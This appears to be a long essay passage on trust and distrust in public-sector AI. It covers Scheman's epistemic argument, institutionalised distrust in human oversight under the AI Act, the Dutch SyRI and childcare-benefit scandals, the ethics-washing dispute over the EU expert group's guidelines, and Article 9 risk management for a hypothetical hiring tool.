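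In the same study, adding a right of appeal raised trust only slightly and left the recipients' basic opposition in place, which is a reason for defenders of procedure to be cautious. But the right was hypothetical, and someone who had appealed and won might feel differently. The recipients' opposition also doesn't show that the procedure was unfair, since people can distrust a fair one. And there is often no vote, because technical experts decide which risks are acceptable.

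The remaining reply is that people don't all have to live under one ranking. A hospital can tolerate many false alarms from a triage program, because a missed heart attack can kill, while a welfare office should tolerate far fewer. People who care more about privacy than convenience can choose stricter settings on their phones. Amugongo and colleagues cite surveys, including one of Africans with an educational interest in AI, in which trust varied considerably with the AI's purpose. Separate standards would fit this pattern better than a single one.

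This works well where people can choose for themselves or where a whole setting calls for the same priorities, but not inside the welfare office. If applicants could choose how readily the tool flagged them, those with something to hide would choose never to be flagged. Fairness between younger and older applicants also depends on how the two groups are treated relative to each other, so it requires one rule that covers both. Separate national standards would also be a problem for the EU, which adopted the AI Act partly so that companies could sell the same product in 27 countries.

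With separate standards, "trustworthy" would mean something different for a triage program than for a welfare tool, and a buyer would have to ask which meaning applied. The welfare office could state that its tool finds 80% of the cases in both age groups and flags innocent younger people four times as often as innocent older people. A taxpayer and a younger applicant might draw opposite conclusions from that statement, but each could judge the tool by their own standard.

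## When distrust is reasonable

A younger applicant who learns how often the welfare office's tool flags innocent people her age may well distrust it. The European Commission, which named lack of trust as a main factor holding back AI, would see her distrust as part of the problem. Most of the ethics guidelines that Reinhardt examined likewise treat a lack of trust as something to overcome. But if trust is valuable only where it is well placed, as O'Neill argues, people also need to distrust systems that are not trustworthy.

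### Distrust, missing trust and vigilance

People can lack trust in a system without distrusting it. D'Cruz points out in *Trust and Distrust* that someone can neither trust nor distrust her colleagues as financial planners, because she has no evidence of how competent or honest they would be. An applicant who moved to the city last week is in the same position with the welfare office.

Distrust is a negative expectation. For example, a father distrusts the tax office if it once falsely accused him of fraud and he opens its next letter expecting another accusation.

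Vigilance requires neither trust nor distrust. An auditor may check fifty of an office's decisions every month and expect to find them all in order. Political theorists sometimes call this vigilance "liberal distrust", and Bertsou, in *Rethinking political distrust*, warns against confusing it with the attitude of citizens who expect their government to harm them.

The newcomer and the father need different things from officials. A clear leaflet about the tool might win the newcomer over, but the father might read it as propaganda. His distrust is also likely to spread. D'Cruz observes that people can easily limit trust to one kind of task, but find it harder to limit distrust. If a woman won't let a friend rewire her house because he doesn't know the limits of his skill, she has a reason to worry about his plumbing too. Similarly, the father may distrust a welfare office because of misconduct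 at a tax office, whether or not the welfare office did anything wrong.

### A bad record and a good certificate

Suppose the welfare office tells the father that independent experts have certified its tool. He may still be right not to believe it, according to an argument the philosopher Naomi Scheman first made in 2001. *Reply to Louise Antony* (Scheman, 2013) restates the argument in answer to a critic.

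Scheman starts from the fact that people learn most of what they know from others and can't check it themselves, so whether they are justified in believing a source depends partly on how that source has treated them. Some people may have no good reason to accept a claim even when it is true and rests on excellent methods. She compares them to the townspeople in the story of the boy who cried wolf. When the wolf comes, the boy knows what he has seen and reports it sincerely, but it would not be rational for them to believe him.

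In the story of the boy who cried wolf, the townspeople who doubt the boy are reasoning correctly, even on the night they lose their sheep. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wolf comes on 5% of nights, and that the boy always cries out when it does but also cries out on 40% of the other nights. Then only about 12% of his cries mean a wolf. If the same cry came from a sentry who also never missed a wolf but raised a false alarm on only 1% of wolfless nights, the chance of a wolf would be about 84%.

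Scheman wrote about people whom scientific institutions have exploited or misrepresented, but the argument also applies to AI. To the father, a certificate is another official statement, like the accusation against him. He should trust it only as far as he has reason to think the certifier would have spoken up if the tool were bad.

Scheman argues that people in a subordinate position often can't investigate for themselves or find someone better to rely on, as the townspeople could by looking for the wolf or hiring a better sentry. An applicant can't inspect the tool's code or take her claim to a rival welfare office, and her dependence will last as long as the arrangement that produces it.

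The critic, Louise Antony, accepts that there is a problem but calls it political. In the passage Scheman quotes, Antony argues that powerful people's methods of inquiry are good enough and that they fail to learn because they don't care. Scheman thinks distrust also weakens the methods, because people who distrust an inquiry don't contribute what they know. An assessor who consults only applicants willing to talk to officials will probably hear little from people like the father.

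The argument covers only what people should believe, but how they should act also depends on the stakes. A 12% chance of a wolf may be enough reason to walk up the hill. A patient who doubts a hospital's claims about its triage program might be wise to use it anyway if the alternative is no care.

Scheman doesn't excuse all disbelief, either. She thinks people who deny climate change because they get all their news from outlets that deny it are not justified, since they ought to have known better. This line is hard to draw in practice, because almost anyone can find some past arrogance to hold against an institution. Mistreatment also doesn't make people good judges. Scheman concedes that it can damage their thinking, and Engelstad (2025), in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, argues that members of marginalised groups are disposed to many of the same intellectual vices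 as everyone else.

Officials also can't assume that a minority distrusts them. According to Bertsou, minorities in established democracies routinely trust politics more than majorities do, though African Americans are an exception.

### How checks might let people trust

Democracies have long built distrust of the powerful into their institutions, even when no one suspects a particular official of wrongdoing. Warren's *Democracy and Trust* traces liberal democracy to distrust of traditional political and religious authorities. Voting, free speech and the separation of powers let people challenge those who claim their trust, and limit the harm that trusted people can do. Elections can remove bad officials, courts can overturn unlawful decisions, and auditors and reporters look for what officials want to hide.

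In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, the sociologist Sztompka (1997) argues that building distrust into institutions in this way makes people more trusting. To see how this could work, suppose the welfare office offers faster payment to applicants who let it read their bank records. An applicant values the speed at €100, but would lose €900 if the office misread the records and withheld her money. It makes sense for her to accept only if she is more than 90% confident that the office will handle the records properly. If a court would recover €600 of the €900 for her, she needs to be only more than 75% confident.

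So far the court has made it safer for her to rely on the office without improving her opinion of it. Her opinion should improve only if she thinks the prospect of losing in court makes officials more careful. An appeal that nobody has heard of, or that takes four years, will neither make it safer to rely on the office nor improve her opinion of it.

Sztompka's second paradox is that checks support trust most when people seldom have to use them, because they then work as insurance in the background. But a court may have few cases because officials behave well or because victims have given up, and citizens can tell which only if somebody occasionally looks for breaches.

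The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Warren reports that Ronald Inglehart's analysis of surveys from 41 countries did not find that democratic institutions were an important cause of trust between people. In *Worrying about trust*, Sztompka himself calls it a puzzle that trust in rulers has kept declining while democracy has spread. One possible explanation is that elections and a free press reveal misconduct that used to stay hidden, in which case lower trust may be better placed. Surveys that record only how much people trust their rulers can't show whether it is.

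### Distrusting the people who watch the machine

In *Trust in AI Ethics*, Reinhardt (2023) applies the idea to AI and suggests that society may need structures that "institutionalize" distrust, such as mandatory auditing and monitoring, more than it needs greater trust in AI. Reinhardt leaves the design of these structures open.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux, who led the review of nine studies on trust in public-sector AI, proposes a design for one part of the problem, the people who are supposed to supervise AI. He examines the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which set demanding requirements for them. They should understand a high-risk system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, be able to override or stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.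 The legislators kept these requirements in the Act they adopted in 2024.

Laux complains that the proposal required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. He cites a survey of oversight policies, which concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them. Overseers may lack skill or time, or they may be bored. An auditor may go easy on a company in the hope of working for it again.

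Laux distinguishes people who influence a decision while it is being made, such as a caseworker who decides whether to act on the tool's alarm, from people who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or an appeal board. He wants institutions to assume that either might fail, and adapts six principles from Sztompka's work. In the welfare office they might look like this:

- Justification: before relying on caseworkers to catch the tool's mistakes, the office shows by experiment that they can.
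- Periodical mandates: the office changes its auditors regularly, so that none of them comes to depend on its business. New auditors will know less about the tool.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, so that one careless or corrupt member does less damage. The Commission proposed that two people should confirm the results of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Laux thinks two are too few to gain much from pooling their judgement, and that a third would be needed for that.
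- Limited powers: no single watchdog has the last word, and auditors with similar technical skill check one another.
- Justiciability and accountability: applicants can appeal, and someone answers for oversight that fails.
- Transparency: the office publishes how its caseworkers supervise the tool and how well they did when tested, in terms that ordinary people can follow.

The demand for evidence matters because bad oversight can produce good statistics. In the earlier example, 560 of the tool's 700 alarms were right, so caseworkers who approved every alarm without reading it would be right 80% of the time. To meet that demand, the office would have to report how many of the 140 false alarms the caseworkers stopped, which in this case is none.

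Laux expects the principles to work better against bad incentives than against lack of skill. Rotating auditors may even reduce their competence. Laux also warns that it is easier to agree on tests for safety than for fairness.

### Systems that meet every requirement

Laux wants distrust built into the design of institutions so that citizens can trust them. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025), Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues think that citizens should sometimes remain distrustful even when a system meets every item on a list like the expert group's. They define "healthy distrust" as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in its social setting.

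Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates people's risk of future illness. A health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified the program, but the researchers suggest three reasons a customer might still be right to distrust it: the insurer earns more if it overestimates her risk, she can't see how the scoring works, or such decisions should never be left to a machine.

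These reasons differ in strength. If she can't get an adequate explanation, the program arguably fails the expert group's transparency requirement, so it doesn't meet the whole list. The objection to machines deciding at all is a moral view that other reasonable people reject. The conflict of interest supports the claim best, because no improvement to the software removes it, and the insurer could still adjust the program after it was certified.

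Even if the insurer's risk scores are perfectly accurate, they will leave a high-risk customer worse off. Whether her hostility counts as distrust depends on how distrust is defined. On Katherine Hawley's account, which D'Cruz discusses, people can distrust someone only over a commitment, and the insurer never promised to keep her premium low. Her grievance is about how society pays for illness, and she could have it even if she fully trusted the insurer's calculations.

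One test case is SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch system that linked records from different government agencies to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. The authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. Although SyRI had a basis in law, civil rights groups and a trade union federation took the state to court, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The state had not disclosed how the risk model worked, so neither the court nor the residents could check it.

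The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The country's data protection authority found that the tax administration had used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator when selecting applications for scrutiny. For years, until October 2019, the highest administrative court upheld the practice of reclaiming a family's entire benefit over small errors. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

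People were right to distrust SyRI and the tax administration's selection system, and official approval was no reason to trust either. Neither met every requirement, since SyRI was secret and the tax administration's selection was discriminatory. Amsterdam's Smart Check came closer, but it also fell short because some bias remained.

The Dutch record therefore supports a more modest claim than the one Paaßen and colleagues make, but one that matters more in practice. Applicants learn that a tool meets every requirement only through officials' assurances, which Dutch applicants had good reason to discount. Amsterdam also gave them a reason to think a little better of the city when it scrapped its own tool over the bias.

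The two legal cases also bear on Sztompka's paradox. A court stopped the state in the SyRI case, but in the childcare affair a court stood by while families went into debt, failing parents who had relied on it for protection. Bertsou says that citizens who still distrust a state with checks in place must think either that its people and results are bad or that the checks don't work, and these parents had grounds to think both.

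### What distrust costs

Distrust can be reasonable and still leave people worse off, as when patients refuse an accurate diagnostic system and see a doctor who errs more often. Scheman accepts that the consequences of reasonable disbelief can be catastrophic. If women distrust the triage program and withhold their records from its developers, the next version will have less data from women and may serve them worse, which would give them more reason to distrust it.

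When distrust does harm, it often harms people whom the institution has already wronged. *Skepticism the virtue of preemptive distrust*, a philosophical essay, counts distrust among the "burdened virtues", Lisa Tessman's term for traits that people need to survive oppression but that don't necessarily help them flourish. A father who distrusts an institution that has let him down protects himself from another disappointment, but he may also leave money unclaimed that his children need.

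Paaßen and colleagues argue that past discrimination and surveillance, together with the constant flow of hyped proposals, justify some delay in using a helpful system while everyone gets over their distrust. Their argument is reasonable for a tool that selects people for fraud investigations, but much less convincing for a program that detects heart attacks, where delay can kill. They also admit that distrust takes knowledge and time that many people lack, and that an applicant who distrusts a welfare tool may have to submit to it anyway.

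Other people can manufacture distrust. A company could spread doubts about a rival's sound product, and a politician can portray every official as corrupt. Bertsou reports that trust in government switches along party lines after a change of government, so some citizens' distrust depends more on who is in power than on what the government does. Trust is no harder to manipulate, as the Madoff case showed.

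Constant checking could also wear trust down. A caseworker whose colleagues re-examine her every decision may conclude that the office thinks badly of her, and applicants who hear about repeated inspections may assume that something is wrong. Sztompka advises using checks sparingly out of a similar concern, but this is risky for a new technology with only a short record of good performance, since nobody yet knows which breaches to expect. Frequent routine checks, announced in advance and applied to every office, should be less insulting than sudden inspections of a single office.

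### Telling whether distrust is warranted

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the townspeople distrust the boy when he is finally telling the truth. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, calls distrust warranted when its object is actually untrustworthy. By this definition, the townspeople's distrust was unwarranted, although it was reasonable given what they knew. An institution that faces this kind of distrust gains nothing by calling people irrational. Scheman thinks it has to make the case that it deserves trust and ask how it looks to those it has harmed.

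Whether distrust of a system is warranted depends on the reason for it. Bertsou groups the reasons into incompetence, unethical conduct and interests that conflict with one's own, and each calls for different evidence. Error rates for the relevant group can show incompetence. A journalist could detect dishonesty by comparing the welfare office's statements about its tool with its internal test results. To identify a conflict of interest, it helps to ask who pays for a mistake. If a false alarm costs the office nothing and the applicant two months' income, she has a reason for distrust even before anyone counts the false alarms.

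A bad record is evidence about the present only to the extent that its causes persist. The father's experience should weigh heavily if the welfare office uses the same data as the tax office did and its decisions are just as hard to contest. It should weigh less if applicants now see the evidence against them and win appeals within weeks.

Asking what would change a distrustful person's mind also helps show whether the distrust is reasonable. The welfare office could let an applicants' group choose its own expert, give that expert access to the tool under privacy rules, and promise to publish the findings whatever they were. If the expert found undisclosed bias, the group's distrust would have been warranted. If the expert found none and appeals worked as promised year after year, distrust that stayed as strong would need another basis, such as the belief that nobody should profile welfare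 applicants at all. That belief may be right, but testing the tool could not support or refute it.

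## How the EU guidelines were drafted and the charge of ethics washing

Someone who thinks that nobody should profile welfare applicants wants the practice ruled out, not a more trustworthy tool for doing it. Some members of the EU's expert group felt the same way about certain uses of AI, and for a time the group planned to name those uses in the Guidelines as "red lines", but the final text has none. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who had helped to draft the red lines, accused industry of "ethics washing", which means using ethical debate to look responsible while delaying or avoiding binding rules.

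### Nine months of drafting

The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, published in March 2018, sought up to 30 unpaid members for a group that would advise on AI policy and propose ethics guidelines. The Commission promised no particular follow-up. About 500 people and organisations applied, according to AlgorithmWatch, which won a place itself. In June the Commission appointed 52 members.

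Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, chaired the group. One working group, under Nozha Boujemaa, drafted the Guidelines, and another, under Barry O'Sullivan, worked on recommendations for policy and investment. The members met nine times before adopting the Guidelines in March 2019.

The group published a first draft on 18 December 2018 and took comments for six weeks. Smuha, who coordinated the group, describes how the 500 or more responses changed the draft. Many commenters thought it confused ethics with law, so that a company might treat good principles as a substitute for legal duties. A small legal task force went through the text to prevent this. The draft had put fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles into a single component of trustworthy AI, but the final version separates "lawful" from "ethical". The group also added the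 passage on trade-offs and replaced the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" with guidance for all AI used in Europe, wherever it came from.

Other comments contradicted each other, with some people finding the draft too pessimistic about AI and others too optimistic. The members were just as divided, and many thought nine months was too short. They had wanted to test the assessment list on a few real systems before releasing it but ran out of time, so they released it as a pilot.

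### Who sat on the group

Critics objected to the group's membership almost from the start but disagreed on the numbers. Metzinger gave one count on slides for the European Parliament in March 2019. AlgorithmWatch gave another in Penner's chapter on EU policy in *European Union*. A later news article, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, gives a third. Commissioner Thierry Breton (2022) gave the Commission's own figures for the final membership in an answer to a parliamentary question.

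| Count | Business | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies and others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's slides | 23 | 19 | 10 | not listed | 52 |
| Penner | 24 | 17 | 5 | 6 | 52 |
| *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 56 |
| Breton | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 50 |

Part of the difference comes from changes in the membership. Breton explained that the Commission used a reserve list to replace members who left, and AlgorithmWatch itself had left by October 2018. The counters also sorted members differently. Metzinger had no heading for public bodies such as the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, so he must have put them under another one. In *No red lines*, an April 2019 news report, Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies, or 26 including lobbying associations. The totals don't show how each counter classified each member, so some of the difference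 remains unexplained.

Counts of the expert group that drafted the guidelines vary, but in all of them business supplied between 44% and 50% of the members, and civil society far less. Klöver and Fanta found only four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained to them that the group had no academic expert on data protection, while SAP was in effect represented three times.

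Breton defended the group's makeup by saying that it also had to advise on investment, and that the Commission needed companies of various sizes and sectors to cover the subject. This is a fair reason to include business, but hardly a reason to give it four times as many seats as civil society.

Under the Commission's rules, the group was to decide by consensus, so a faction could keep something out of the text without having a majority. A simple majority would settle any vote, and even 26 of the 52 members would have been one short of that, so business could not have outvoted everyone else.

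### From red lines to critical concerns

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, to define the red lines. They held several workshops and came up with uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

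According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Molavi Vasse'i (2019) writes in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that the word "non-negotiable" was also removed and that the red lines became "critical concerns". Molavi Vasse'i's account of the dispute relies on Metzinger's, so it isn't independent confirmation.

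Smuha notes that the final section of the Guidelines still discusses some of these subjects, namely covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. The group also kept some firm language, exempting a few rights from any balancing and stating that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the use of an AI system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger's complaint that the document contains no non-negotiable principles is therefore a little too strong.

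He was right that the final text had lost something important. Suppose a city wants to score its residents for good behaviour. A red line would have prohibited this. Under the final text, the city itself decides whether there is an acceptable trade-off, and it will probably find one because it wants the system.

The group also cut a section on long-term risks, but for different reasons. Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become intelligent enough to act independently, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but wanted the risk on record. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. According to Smuha, the members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. Only a footnote remains, in which some members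 call such developments possible long-term risks and "many others" call them unrealistic.

Industry may have welcomed the section's removal, but the reported threats came from academics. Smuha says that opinions on the most controversial points often did not divide by sector, whether business, academia or civil society. Bergmann worked for a company and helped draft the red lines, which supports her account. The dispute over the red lines seems to have divided more by sector, at least according to Metzinger and Pachl, who were both on the losing side.

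### Metzinger's charge

On his slides, Metzinger defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. It begins when companies fund ethics institutes, send people to expert groups and write their own codes of conduct. Klöver and Fanta mention an institute in Munich that Facebook financed. The resulting debate may be sincere, but it gives the public the impression that somebody is dealing with the problem. While legislators wait for the experts to finish, companies can continue with business models that a law might have disrupted. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes a newspaper article in which Metzinger wrote that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time".

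Wagner had already raised this concern in 2018, when he described ethics as the new "industry self-regulation", an easy option for governments that could not or would not regulate. Metzinger also blamed politicians, who in his view sometimes make a show of ethics because it is easier than making law.

The most concrete evidence of delay comes from November 2018, when, according to Klöver and Fanta, the group stopped discussing recommendations for legislation because it feared that the Guidelines would be late. This could only benefit Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. However, the group made up any time it lost. It published the final recommendations on 26 June 2019, and the Commission's original timetable had scheduled them for that summer.

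Metzinger judged the Guidelines more generously than the phrase "ethics washing" suggests. In extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them a compromise of which he was not proud, "but which is nevertheless the best in the world on the subject". He thought their basis in European fundamental rights was excellent and their principles at least acceptable, but that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been lost.

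The EU guidelines could be better than anything in China or the United States and still help companies postpone a law. Poor guidelines would be less useful for that purpose, because nobody would think they made a law unnecessary.

Metzinger wanted universities to take over the debate from industry, and proposed spending 12.5% of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network of universities. He represented the European University Association in the group, so he too was asking for something that would benefit those he spoke for. He was therefore not a neutral observer, though he could still be right about industry.

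### Trustworthiness as a selling point

Metzinger also thought that the phrase "trustworthy AI" was really about developing future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy. The group was open about its commercial aims. *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) quotes a sentence from the Guidelines in which the group says it wants producers "to get a competitive advantage by embedding Trustworthy AI" in what they sell. In January 2019, group member Köszegi wrote in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Europe needed to find its "unique selling proposition in AI".

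Critics worry that the commercial aim behind "trustworthy AI" affects what people mean by trust and who decides what deserves it. Advertising a virtue is not wrong if the seller has it. A carmaker that advertises safety has a reason to build safe cars, as long as buyers can find out whether they are safe.

In *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) reviewed over 100 publications on AI and society, including 65 journal articles and 29 government strategies and white papers. They conclude that policymakers and scholars increasingly write about trust as a commodity. Sometimes these publications treat trust as something the public should give blindly because AI is coming anyway. Sometimes they treat it as a raw material, as when the Nordic Council of Ministers described trust as "a type of gold" for the Nordic countries. Often they treat it as a means to other benefits, such as the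 uptake of AI. The European Commission's argument that a lack of trust holds back uptake fits this last description.

Krüger and Wilson admit that their sample is selective. They present telling quotations but don't count how many publications treat trust in each of these ways, or compare earlier years with later ones. Their study shows that the habit exists in several governments, but it is weak evidence that it is growing. They argue more convincingly that a government that asks how to obtain more trust can easily forget to ask whether its systems deserve any. O'Neill makes a similar complaint about campaigns to "rebuild trust".

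Stamboliev and Christiaens read the Guidelines and the group's later policy recommendations closely, using the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a word that people with conflicting aims can unite behind because its meaning is left open. One of their examples is "sustainability", which both supporters of green growth and people who want the economy to shrink can demand. "Trustworthy AI" united lawyers, ethicists and industry in the same way, so on this reading its vagueness was useful and not simply a mistake.

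But they think that industry led the coalition, and they give three reasons:

- The group treated the growth of AI as settled and brought in ethics to limit the damage. Stamboliev and Christiaens compare its role to that of a fire extinguisher.
- The section on tensions discusses conflicts between ethical principles, such as fairness and autonomy, but not conflicts between ethics and profit. When Amazon's recruitment software turned out to be biased against women, they argue, fairness was in conflict with the wish to screen applicants cheaply.
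- The assessment list is addressed to managers. A question such as "Did you assess the type and scope of data in your data sets?" means nothing to the person whose job application the software rejects.

The point about the assessment list is the easiest to verify, and it matters because the people who have to decide whether to trust a system are mostly not the ones answering the questions. The argument that the group treated the growth of AI as settled is more disputable, since the group did say that some systems should not go ahead in their proposed form. Assigning "robust" to industry and "ethical" to ethicists, as Stamboliev and Christiaens do, is also too simple, because a patient has at least as much interest in a robust triage program as its manufacturer does. Stamboliev and Christiaens accept that theirs is a partial reading of one document, and they do not dismiss its ethics as a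 useless veneer. They want ethicists to stop seeking consensus with industry and fight openly over what "trustworthy" should mean.

Bareis's *The trustification of AI* (2024) extends the criticism to the AI Act. It compares the EU's policy texts with theories of trust and finds that the Act treats trust more as a European selling point than as a defined concept. The EU presents its whole system of conformity checks as trustworthy without explaining what trust in AI would involve. Bareis calls this slightly circular, because AI seems to count as trustworthy once the EU has dealt with it. The expert group, by contrast, borrowed a definition of trust from the research literature for its glossary.

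### The defence

In 2019 Smuha, writing in her own name, argued that critics who attacked the Guidelines for being voluntary were blaming the wrong body. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make law. The group had said it did not want to replace regulation, many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had announced a pause in making new ones.

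She also pointed out that the Guidelines were only half of the group's work. In its June 2019 recommendations, the group asked the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns and to consider making traceability, auditability and advance checks compulsory for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. These requests count against the claim that the purpose of the exercise was to prevent regulation. The register entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists helping to prepare legislation among the group's official tasks.

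Her reply on industry's influence is less convincing. She argued that the consensus rule stopped any one group of members from imposing its views, and that anyone could have written a dissent. Nobody wrote one, and Metzinger signed with the rest. But the critics complained that industry had taken something out of the text, and a consensus rule makes that easier. Members who wanted red lines could accept a text without them or risk having no text.

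Fanny Hidvegi, policy manager at the digital rights organisation Access Now, was a member of the group. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, which she wrote with a colleague, defends the Guidelines with reservations. They thought the Commission had appointed too many business representatives, and they called on it to draw red lines so that trustworthy AI would not become "just an empty brand name". But they valued the group's decision to derive its principles from fundamental rights. Because those rights are already law in the EU, they expected it to be easier to move from these voluntary principles to regulation than if the group had made up its own list of values.

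### Whether the law answers the charge

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's incoming president, said in 2019 that she would propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office. In that time the Commission published only its White Paper on AI. It did not propose a regulation until 2021, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, considered the plan to check AI products before sale the White Paper's strongest proposal. But they complained that the Commission had written the paper without direct input from the group, and concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Metzinger had objected in 2019 that ethics was taking the place of law, and he now objected that the Commission had dropped the ethics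 while preparing a law. Both complaints make sense if the Commission had never taken the ethicists very seriously.

The Act went further than the Guidelines on the red lines. Of the four uses that Metzinger described, it bans some forms of social scoring and, with exceptions, live face recognition by the police in public places. It also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not cover the fourth use, military systems.

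This refutes the strongest version of the charge, that ethics would replace regulation. It also gives some support to Access Now's prediction, because the Commission took up the group's seven requirements when it planned the law. However, the Commission might have regulated just as readily without them.

The claim that the Guidelines delayed the law is harder to judge. Twenty months passed between the group's appointment and the White Paper, which is roughly the longest delay the group's work could have caused. The actual delay was probably much shorter, because the Commission would have needed some of that time anyway to consult people and find the gaps in existing law.

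The Act doesn't show what industry intended either, since an attempt to prevent a law can fail. In July 2020, five months after the White Paper, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) announced that the group had found European citizens "well protected from potential harm or discrimination", and that the main obstacles to AI were a lack of skills, data and infrastructure. A year earlier, the group had asked the EU to consider compulsory checks. The lobbying association was using the group's work to suggest that citizens needed little further protection, much as Metzinger had warned, but this doesn't show that companies joined the group in 2018 for that purpose. Their internal papers from that year might settle the question, as might Bonefeld-Dahl's account of why the red lines had to be removed.

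## Trustworthiness as acceptable risk in the AI Act

Article 1 of the AI Act names trustworthy AI as a goal, but no later article requires companies to make their products trustworthy. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems must instead reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". Laux and colleagues, who doubted that the Act could engineer trust, also think the EU has confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A company may consider its system's risks acceptable without giving the people assessed by that system any reason to trust it.

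Most of these rules do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The Act mostly sorts systems by what people use them for, so the same language model could face almost no rules when it suggests recipes and strict ones when it ranks job applicants.

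| Category | Examples | What the Act does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Some social scoring; most emotion recognition at work | Bans them | February 2025, with two more bans from December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, emergency triage | Sets requirements for sale and use | December 2027 |
| High-risk products | AI safety components of lifts; many AI medical devices | Sets requirements for sale and use | August 2028 |
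| Systems that could mislead people about what they are seeing | Chatbots, deepfakes | Requires disclosure | Mostly August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Encourages voluntary codes | No binding date |

(A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.)

The high-risk uses come from a list of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list covers the triage program and very probably the welfare office's tool too. Legislators chose these areas in advance, so nobody has to measure a particular program's risk before it counts as high-risk. A provider can avoid the classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task, but this exception does not apply to systems that profile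 people.

### A hiring tool under Article 9

Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and employers interview the applicants with the highest scores. Evaluating candidates is on the list, and scoring people on their career histories is profiling, so the program is high-risk. In the Act's terms, the company is the "provider" and each employer is a "deployer".

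The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the company, as the provider, to run a risk management system, starting by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company tests the program on 1,000 well-qualified applicants who have taken a career break and 1,000 who have not. The program scores 120 of the first group too low for an interview, but only 50 of the second. Most of the people with breaks are women who were looking after children, so the company has found a risk to equal treatment.

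The company then has to estimate how serious the risks are, both when employers use the program as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, some recruiters will probably reject everyone below 60 without reading the applications, even if the manual tells them not to. Once the program is on sale, the company also has to evaluate any new risks that show up in the data from its use.

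Article 9 sets an order for dealing with the risks. The company should first eliminate or reduce them through design, as far as this is technically feasible. It retrains the program to ignore gaps between jobs, which cuts the number of wrongly rejected applicants with career breaks from 120 to 80. It then controls the risks that are left by having a recruiter read every application just below the cut-off, which lowers wrongful rejections to 60 among people with career breaks and 40 among the others. Finally, it explains the remaining weakness to employers and offers them training.

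The company now has to decide whether this is good enough. Article 9 requires that "the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". It also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand, but it gives no figures. The results for the groups, 6% and 4%, are two percentage points apart, so the program passes if the company decided in advance to tolerate a difference of three points and fails if it chose one.

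Article 9 also doesn't say who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. In practice the provider does, since it is responsible for meeting the requirements and, for a hiring tool, carries out the conformity assessment itself. Technical standards may eventually narrow the provider's choices, but the paper *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls for further official guidance as well.

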